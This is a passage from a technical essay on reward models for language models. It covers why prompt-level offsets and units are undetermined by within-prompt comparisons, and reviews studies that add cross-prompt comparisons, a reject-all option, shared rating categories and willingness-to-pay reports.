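(1/n) · Σ e_j² = (1/n) · Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

Suppose two responses to a prompt have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 3 and 2. The errors are −1 and 0, so their variance and their squared mean both equal 0.25. A prompt offset adds the same amount to both scores, so it changes only the squared mean. Adding 0.5, for example, reduces the squared mean to zero and leaves the variance at 0.25.

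One version of the training used both parts. Another replaced each prompt's mean rating with the mean of a different prompt, chosen at random. The third version dropped the second part, which leaves the offsets as unconstrained as under the Bradley–Terry loss. Each version used the same 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, two sizes of language model and five random seeds. The evaluation used 1,123 other prompts.

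| Size and prompt means | Mean rating of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion, correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion, omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Using the correct means improved the selection by about 0.1 points over either alternative, for every seed at both sizes. The models trained without means ranked responses within prompts most accurately but selected worse sets, so a benchmark that tests only comparisons within prompts would have given the wrong model for this task the highest score.

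A related experiment compared models trained on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different responses and raters, and included a Bradley–Terry model. At the larger size, the model trained with correct means selected responses with an average rating of 3.22 on the original HelpSteer pool, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley–Terry model. Their training settings were tuned separately, so the difference isn't due to the means alone. Still, 3.04 is well below what the released models trained on pairs achieved. A reward model can have informative offsets even when the loss doesn't require them, but developers can't rely on this.

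### Moving a cutoff to new prompts

A cutoff that keeps a certain share of responses on one set of prompts may keep a different share on another. For each of six reward models, *Poolwise* set a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same cutoffs kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept between 46% and 60% for five of the models, and 32% to 33% for the sixth, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

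A pass rate may be higher because the new responses are better. The responses that passed on HelpSteer2 had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as those that passed on the half used to set the cutoffs. But a larger share of them were bad. For DPA-Mistral-7B, about 8% had ratings below 2, compared with about 1% on that half. The two datasets had different raters and rating procedures, so neither comparison is exact. A developer who needs a certain number of responses, or needs to limit the share of bad ones, should recheck the cutoff on each new source of data.

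Evidence also suggests that some offsets don't reflect quality. On the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, every released reward model gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A fixed cutoff would therefore remove too many responses to long prompts.

### Limits of the evidence

Average helpfulness is also open to the objection about averaging ordinal scales, since a different spacing of the ratings could change the size of the losses and perhaps their direction. *Poolwise* lists averaged ordinal ratings among its limitations. The results on checkable instructions are less open to this objection because each response either complies or doesn't, and any two numbers that put compliance above failure give the same order of averages. All six models also did worse on these instructions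 after centring.

The size of the loss also depended on which language models wrote the references. No set of references isolates the offset from everything else that varies between prompts. The three datasets differ in subject, source of responses and measure of quality, so it is impossible to tell from them which of these matters. The weights of some models from one of the training experiments were lost. Retrained versions gave the same ranking of the methods but agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of pairs within prompts.

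Pooled selection by raw scores found responses that people rated more highly, but a preliminary experiment did not show that filtering training data this way produces a better language model. *Poolwise* filtered training data by raw scores and by centred scores, which gave quite different sets, and trained a policy on each. Both policies won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from. The judges were inconsistent when the order of the two responses changed, so the experiment can't establish that the filters are equally good either.

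### Pooled agreement and choices within a prompt

Scores that compare prompts well may still be poor at choosing between responses to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this when GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 is a language model judge, not a reward model trained on pairs, but in both cases a correlation over pooled scores mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt.

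The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, a level many developers would find acceptable. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's mean from both, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation within prompts therefore contributes about 0.27 · √(0.26 · 0.19), or 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47. Nearly all the rest arises because prompts with higher average judge scores also tended to have higher average reference scores.

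That agreement can't help with best-of-four selection. When the judge picked one of the four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. It picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and scored both responses equally in about two-thirds of pairs. Landesberg then showed the same judge two responses at a time and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, though both figures are raised by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response. Among pairs that the judge had scored equally but the reference scores had not, direct comparison gave a definite answer 98% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. The judge could therefore often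 tell apart responses that it had scored equally.

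## Feedback that fixes a zero or a unit

More comparisons within prompts improve a developer's estimates of the gaps, but no number of them can determine a prompt offset. To fix an offset or a unit, she has to ask people a different kind of question, and each kind requires an assumption about how people answer.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

The most direct change is to have annotators compare a response to prompt P with a response to prompt Q. This connects two groups of responses that were separate in the comparison graph. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer Q's third response to P's first. The log-odds are about 0.5, so Q's third response should lead by 0.5, but its lead in the raw scores is 2.0 (4.0 against 2.0). Lowering Q's scores by 1.5, to 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, gives the correct lead, and no other offset between the two prompts does.

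Once cross-prompt comparisons connect all the prompts, the offsets c(x) become a single constant c. With 50,000 prompts, this takes at least 49,999 such comparisons, even if the responses within each prompt are already connected. SHIFT then becomes an ordinary difference scale and COMMON UNIT an interval scale. Even if only the direction of each preference is reliable, enough comparisons put all the responses on one ordinal scale.

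The claim that Q's worst response is better than P's best is now meaningful, and it is true in this example. Claims about which responses a pooled selection keeps are also meaningful. Under SHIFT or COMMON UNIT, developers can also compare mean scores over different sets of prompts. A cutoff at 3 is still arbitrary because c can move every score, but a cutoff set at the score of a particular response is not arbitrary.

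Choices between responses to different prompts can also test whether the prompts share a unit. After the correction, Q's first response scores 1.5 higher than P's first response, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 82% of people will prefer it. If 95% prefer it, either the two prompts don't share a unit or the formula doesn't hold.

In 2024, Sun tested cross-prompt comparisons with simulated annotators. Six language models, three base models with and without extra fine-tuning, each generated ten responses to every training prompt. A "golden" reward model scored the responses in place of human judges. From each pair, the simulated annotator picked the higher-scoring response with probability σ(β·gap), where gap is the difference between the two scores and β is usually 1. Sun trained one set of reward models on 40,000 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt, and another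 on 40,000 pairs drawn at random from all the responses. Each reward model then selected the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. The golden model scored the selections higher when the reward model had been trained on random pairs.

This may seem surprising, since best-of-500 selection needs only an order within each prompt. Sun attributes it to the accuracy of the labels. The simulated annotator picks the better of two responses only 55% of the time when their scores differ by 0.2, but 88% of the time when they differ by 2.0. If scores within a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, 67.5% of the labels on same-prompt pairs are correct. If the prompts' mean scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1.0, 72.5% of the labels on cross-prompt pairs are correct.

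A further experiment supports this explanation. Switching to cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, but made little difference when they consisted of the best and the worst.

The experiment doesn't show that people can make cross-prompt comparisons. The golden model scores every response on one scale, so its cross-prompt labels are consistent by construction, whatever its own offsets mean. Offsets also don't affect best-of-500 selection, so the test couldn't show whether the new reward models' scores were comparable across prompts.

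A human judge first has to decide what the question means. Suppose she compares a correct answer to a trivia question with a useful but incomplete answer to a medical one. She picks the first if she asks which answer does its job better, but she may pick the second if she asks which she would rather have, because the medical question matters more. Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to different offsets. If half the annotators use each reading, the fitted offset depends on that mixture and measures neither quantity.

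The instructions therefore have to specify a reading that suits the purpose. A developer filtering training data probably wants the first reading, while one deciding which weaknesses to repair probably wants the second. Judges may also find cross-prompt choices harder and answer them less consistently. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 on these pairs alone, a true lead of 2.0 between prompts looks like a lead of 1.0.

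### An option to reject every response

A developer can also compare responses to one prompt at a time and let annotators answer "none of these". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on such choices. They take the method from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on discrete choice, where the option to choose nothing is called the outside option.

In their model, rejecting every response to prompt x has a value C(x), the threshold a response must reach to be good enough. An annotator adds random noise to each response's score and to C(x), then chooses the highest. If the noise follows the double exponential distribution, the probability of choosing response y_i follows the Plackett–Luce formula, with rejection as an extra option:

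P(y_i) = exp(r(x, y_i)) / (exp(C(x)) + Σ exp(r(x, y_j)))

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(C(x)), and writing R(x, y) for r(x, y) − C(x), gives

P(y_i) = exp(R(x, y_i)) / (1 + Σ exp(R(x, y_j)))

The probability of rejecting everything is 1 divided by the same denominator, so

R(x, y) = log(P(choose y) / P(reject all))

The right-hand side contains only choice probabilities, so R has no free constant. Suppose annotators see P's first two responses, and 50.7% choose the first, 18.6% the second and 30.7% neither. The new scores are log(50.7/30.7) = 0.5 and log(18.6/30.7) = −0.5. They are still 1.0 apart, but zero now falls halfway between them. P's third response is 2.0 below the second, so its new score is −2.5.

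If the formula holds exactly, the only admissible transformation of R is to leave it unchanged. If every prompt has the same unknown noise level, all the scores may be multiplied by the same positive number, which makes R a ratio scale like weight. If the noise level differs between prompts, each prompt's scores may be multiplied by their own positive number. Even if only the direction of each preference is reliable, a positive score stays positive. The claim that more people would accept a response than reject it is therefore meaningful under all these assumptions, and so is a cutoff at zero.

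Scores above zero on different prompts are harder to compare. Suppose C(Q) is 4.7, so Q's responses score 0.3, −0.2 and −0.7. When each is the only response offered, 62% of people accept P's first response and 57% accept Q's first. P's response isn't necessarily better, because people may be stricter about Q. Rho and Lee expect a factual question to have a higher threshold than a creative one. The new scores are centred scores with rejection as the reference, so they measure how far a response is from what people will accept on that prompt.

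In 1957, L. L. Thurstone and Lyle Jones proposed a natural zero, or "rational origin", for subjective values. They had people judge combinations of objects as well as single objects, and assumed that a combination is worth the sum of its parts. Suppose two gifts are worth a and b, and both together are worth a + b. If we add c to all three values, the parts add up to a + b + 2c, while the combination is worth a + b + c. These are equal only if c is zero, so the assumption fixes the zero of the scale.

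Thurstone and Jones's method of adding values doesn't suit answers to a prompt, since a second good answer to the same question adds little to the first. Rho and Lee's option to reject avoids sums, but its zero means that a response is only just acceptable, whereas Thurstone and Jones's zero means that an object has no value.

Their formula also has a problem with combinations. If annotators see only P's first response, it predicts that 38% will reject it. If they see two copies of that response, it predicts that only 23% will reject both, although the second copy adds nothing new. This prediction follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Rho and Lee regard as a tolerable approximation when every choice concerns one prompt. If that assumption fails, the estimated zero depends on how many responses annotators see and how similar those responses are.

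The zero also depends on which choices the developer keeps. If she drops half the rejections to balance her data, the odds of acceptance double and every score rises by log 2, or 0.69. P's second response would move from −0.5 to 0.19 and look acceptable. Rho and Lee warn against such rebalancing. They also note that the dataset HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators mark that neither response was valid, but its creators left those cases out of training.

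### A test with film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method on simulated choices. A small language model wrote continuations of film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's score, from −1 to 1, as each continuation's true quality and counted anything above 0 as acceptable. To simulate a choice, they added noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of 0 for the outside option, then recorded the highest as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

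They then used best-of-N selection and accepted the winner if its estimated score was above zero. Unacceptable winners passed this test 104 times with one response per prompt and 210 times with 32. Choosing the highest of many imperfect estimates favours responses that the reward model overrates. The zero had a definite meaning here, but the model was often wrong in placing a particular response above it.

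To fix this, they generate 16 responses and stop if the best one clears a raised cutoff. Otherwise, they generate 16 more and apply a higher cutoff. To set the cutoffs, they collected estimated scores on prompts where the language model rarely produced anything acceptable. If 97% of single responses to such prompts score below zero, the cutoff for the best of 16 is the score that 99.8% of single responses fall below. The best of 16 then also falls below its cutoff about 97% of the time, since 0.998 to the 16th power is about 0.97. In the experiment, the two cutoffs were about 0.60 and 0.75.

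| Method | Unacceptable responses accepted | Share of acceptable responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cutoff at zero | 210 | 95.4% |
| Up to two batches of 16, raised cutoffs | 63 | 65.7% |
| Up to two batches of 16, cutoff at zero | 225 | 95.4% |

Raising the cutoffs prevented 70% of the wrong acceptances, but the system also rejected about a third of the acceptable responses. With the cutoff left at zero, the two-batch method mainly saved time, running 23% faster than best-of-32.

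These results show that the method can recover a zero when choices follow its formula. The outside option's score was 0 on every prompt, so the results don't show that the method can recover a different threshold for each prompt. They also don't show how consistently people would use the option to reject.

### Ratings in shared categories

People can put each response into a category, such as "bad", "acceptable" or "good", instead of comparing responses. If the categories mean the same thing on every prompt, the labels can rank responses in different categories even when they answer different prompts and no one has compared them. The labels are only ordinal, so they give the order of the categories but not the distances between them.

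Ordinal regression can use such labels without assuming equal steps. In its usual form, it gives each response a score and places cutpoints t1, t2, t3 and so on along the same axis. The probability that a rater chooses a category above k is

P(label above k) = σ(r(x, y) − t_k)

With four categories and cutpoints at 0, 0.5 and 3, a response with a score of 1.0 has a 73% chance of a label above 1, a 62% chance of a label above 2 and a 12% chance of a label above 3. The most likely label is 3, with a probability of 50%. The data determine the cutpoints along with the scores, so the categories may have very unequal widths.

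Adding an offset to one prompt's scores now changes the predicted labels for that prompt, because the cutpoints apply to all prompts. The only shift that preserves the predictions adds the same constant to every score and every cutpoint, which leaves the distance between a response's score and a cutpoint unchanged. "This response will probably get a label above 2" is therefore meaningful, and so is a filter that keeps all such responses. If the noise level is unknown, we may also multiply the scores and cutpoints by a common positive factor, which changes neither the truth of the statement nor the responses the filter keeps.

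Without the logistic formula, ratings determine much less. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, treat ratings of simulated robots' behaviour purely as an order. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the solutions of their training loss are exactly the reward functions that score all behaviour in a higher category above all behaviour in a lower one. These functions can rank two behaviours with the same rating in either order. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can supply the missing order. Chen et al. combine ratings with comparisons by adding labels of good, normal and bad to preference pairs and training a reward model to place scores in the matching part of a fixed range. The labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and 0.7 points. Those benchmarks mainly compare responses to the same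 prompt, so they were poorly suited to detecting whether scores became more comparable across prompts.

### Labels from users' replies

Developers can also infer ratings from what users write next. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *WildReward*, using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the follow-ups into five categories, and Peng and colleagues discarded most of the neutral ones. They numbered the four remaining levels from 1 to 4: explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The final dataset has 186,000 labelled responses.

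Their reward model estimates the probabilities that a label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

R = 1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

The score is the average label number that the model expects. Peng and colleagues say that ordinal regression doesn't assume equal intervals, which is true of the training loss, but computing the score this way treats the intervals as equal. Suppose one response will certainly get a 3, while another is equally likely to get a 1 or a 4. Their scores are 3.0 and 2.5. If we numbered the top category 10 instead of 4, the second response would score 5.5 and rank first. The probabilities of a label above 1, 2 and 3 don't depend on the numbering, so a developer could use one of them as the score, such as the probability of a label above 2.

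Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across queries, using 948 responses from conversations held out from training, each labelled as well or badly received. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen well-received response scores higher than a randomly chosen badly received one, regardless of their prompts. WildReward did clearly better than several conventional reward models. However, it had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels come from the same collection and nearly the same labelling procedure. Its better result could be due to the training method, the familiar data or both.

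WildReward was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Peng and colleagues measured this error on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after using half of the pairs to fit a slope and a constant that convert score gaps into probabilities. The low error shows that the rescaled gaps within a prompt predict well which response is correct, but it does not measure offsets between prompts.

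### Strict and lenient raters

Shared categories remove prompt offsets only if raters use them in the same way. We can describe a strict rater by adding a number s to all her cutpoints:

P(label above k) = σ(r(x, y) − t_k − s)

If this rater labels all the responses to one prompt, the rater's strictness s has the same effect as lowering the prompt's scores by s, and no analysis of those labels can separate the two. Chatbot conversations have this structure because each one usually has a single user. To distinguish a strict rater from a bad set of answers, a developer needs several raters per prompt, or raters who each label many prompts. Strictness can also average out across prompts if strict users don't tend to ask particular kinds of question.

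Peng and colleagues found that reward models did better on a standard benchmark when their training labels came from ten times as many users, with the same amount of data. That fits the averaging explanation, but the improvement could also come from the more varied questions that more users ask.

Raters also change their standards over time. Kharyal and colleagues expect people to distinguish finely between poor attempts while a robot is still learning, and to group them together once it improves. Their method therefore lets categories split, merge and appear during training. A response rated "good" in the first week may be rated "normal" by the fourth, so a developer who wants one zero for the whole dataset should have raters label some of the same responses again later.

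Labels can also record something other than the quality a developer cares about. Some WildChat users complained when a model correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000. Training the smaller of their two models without this correction moved its boundary between refusing and answering. Its accuracy at preferring a correct refusal fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72% to 97%.

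### Reports of strength

Even with the option to reject or a set of categories, feedback shows how much better one response is than another only in terms of how consistently people choose it. Correcting a dangerous error in medical advice can produce the same Bradley–Terry gap as correcting a spelling mistake.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that data recording only which response in each pair is better can't always identify the best policy. They consider two policies that differ on two prompts, with each policy better on one. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical data but want different policies, so any training method would fail one of them.

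The paper's remedy is to ask for willingness to pay, a standard tool in economics. Labelers saw two responses and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In a variant, they stated an improvement's value as a multiple of a reference improvement's, which was set at 1. Five labelers provided more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, and said that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one case with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was only "#NAME?". In a case with a low value, 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal.

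To train a reward model on a report w, a developer minimises

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where y′ is the better response. This fixes gaps, so it removes any freedom to stretch one prompt's scores relative to another's. It leaves the prompt offsets free, because they cancel inside the bracket. Like Skalse and colleagues in *STARC*, Whitfill and Slocum prove that only the transformations of COMMON UNIT preserve the ranking of all policies. Reports in dollars also fix the unit.

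A common unit of value can change which policy is better. Policy A's Bradley–Terry score is 1.0 higher than policy B's on prompt P and 0.5 lower on prompt Q, so A has the higher mean score. But if people would pay $1 for A's improvement on P and $4 for B's improvement on Q, B is better by an average of $1.50 per prompt. These amounts still don't determine whether Q's worst response is better than P's best, because they leave each prompt's offset free. Asking what people would pay to receive a response instead of none would also fix a zero.

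### How well choices predict strength

Whitfill and Slocum compared two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward score for each response, which depends on how much more likely training has made that response. One version learned from the choices alone, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other learned from the reported strengths of preference. On new pairs, the gaps between the second version's scores predicted the reported strengths with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than the first version's.

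This suggests that Bradley–Terry gaps predict reported strength poorly, but the figure exaggerates the evidence. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the size of a typical report, so it would have an advantage even if the reports contained no information about which improvements matter most. Comparing correlations, which don't depend on the unit, would be a fairer test. The paper also points out that the reported values are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. But the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in judgements of one pair, and the gaps across many pairs can have any distribution.

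A smaller experiment gives better evidence because it tested the methods against labelers' overall preferences between policies, rather than their reports of strength. Labelers considered two policies that differed on only three prompts. They judged the responses to each prompt, then said which policy they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on reported strengths favoured the policy they preferred (or one they liked equally) 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

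Whitfill and Slocum's main assumption is that each additional dollar is worth as much to a person as the last. A separate problem is that a dollar is worth more to a poor labeler than to a rich one. If a student would pay $1 for a correction and a lawyer would pay $10, the lawyer may just have more money, but adding up the dollars would give the lawyer's preferences ten times the weight of the student's.

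Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by dividing each labeler's reports by their standard deviation, which they justify with their theorem that a reward function may be multiplied by any positive constant. But the theorem allows one constant for all prompts, and this procedure uses a different one for each labeler. If one labeler gets medical questions and reports $2 and $4, while another gets questions of style and reports $0.20 and $0.40, their reports are identical after the division, and the medical corrections no longer count for more. Random assignment of prompts would make such a difference unlikely. Having labelers judge some of the same pairs would help detect it, but no two labelers did so in the training data.

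The table compares the four kinds of feedback, starting from SHIFT for the first three and from SEPARATE UNITS for the last.

| Added feedback | Changes ruled out | Changes still allowed | Newly meaningful claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across prompts | different constants for different prompts | one constant for all scores | Q's worst response is better than P's best | judges apply one standard, equally consistently, to all prompts |
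| Option to reject every response | adding any constant | none | more people would accept this response than reject it | one choice formula covers both responses and rejection |
| Ratings in shared categories | different constants for different prompts | one constant for all scores and cutpoints | this response will probably get a label above 2 | raters place the cutpoints alike on every prompt |
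| Reported strength in money | separate units for different prompts | one constant for each prompt | the improvement on Q is worth four times the improvement on P | a dollar is worth the same to every labeler and at every amount |
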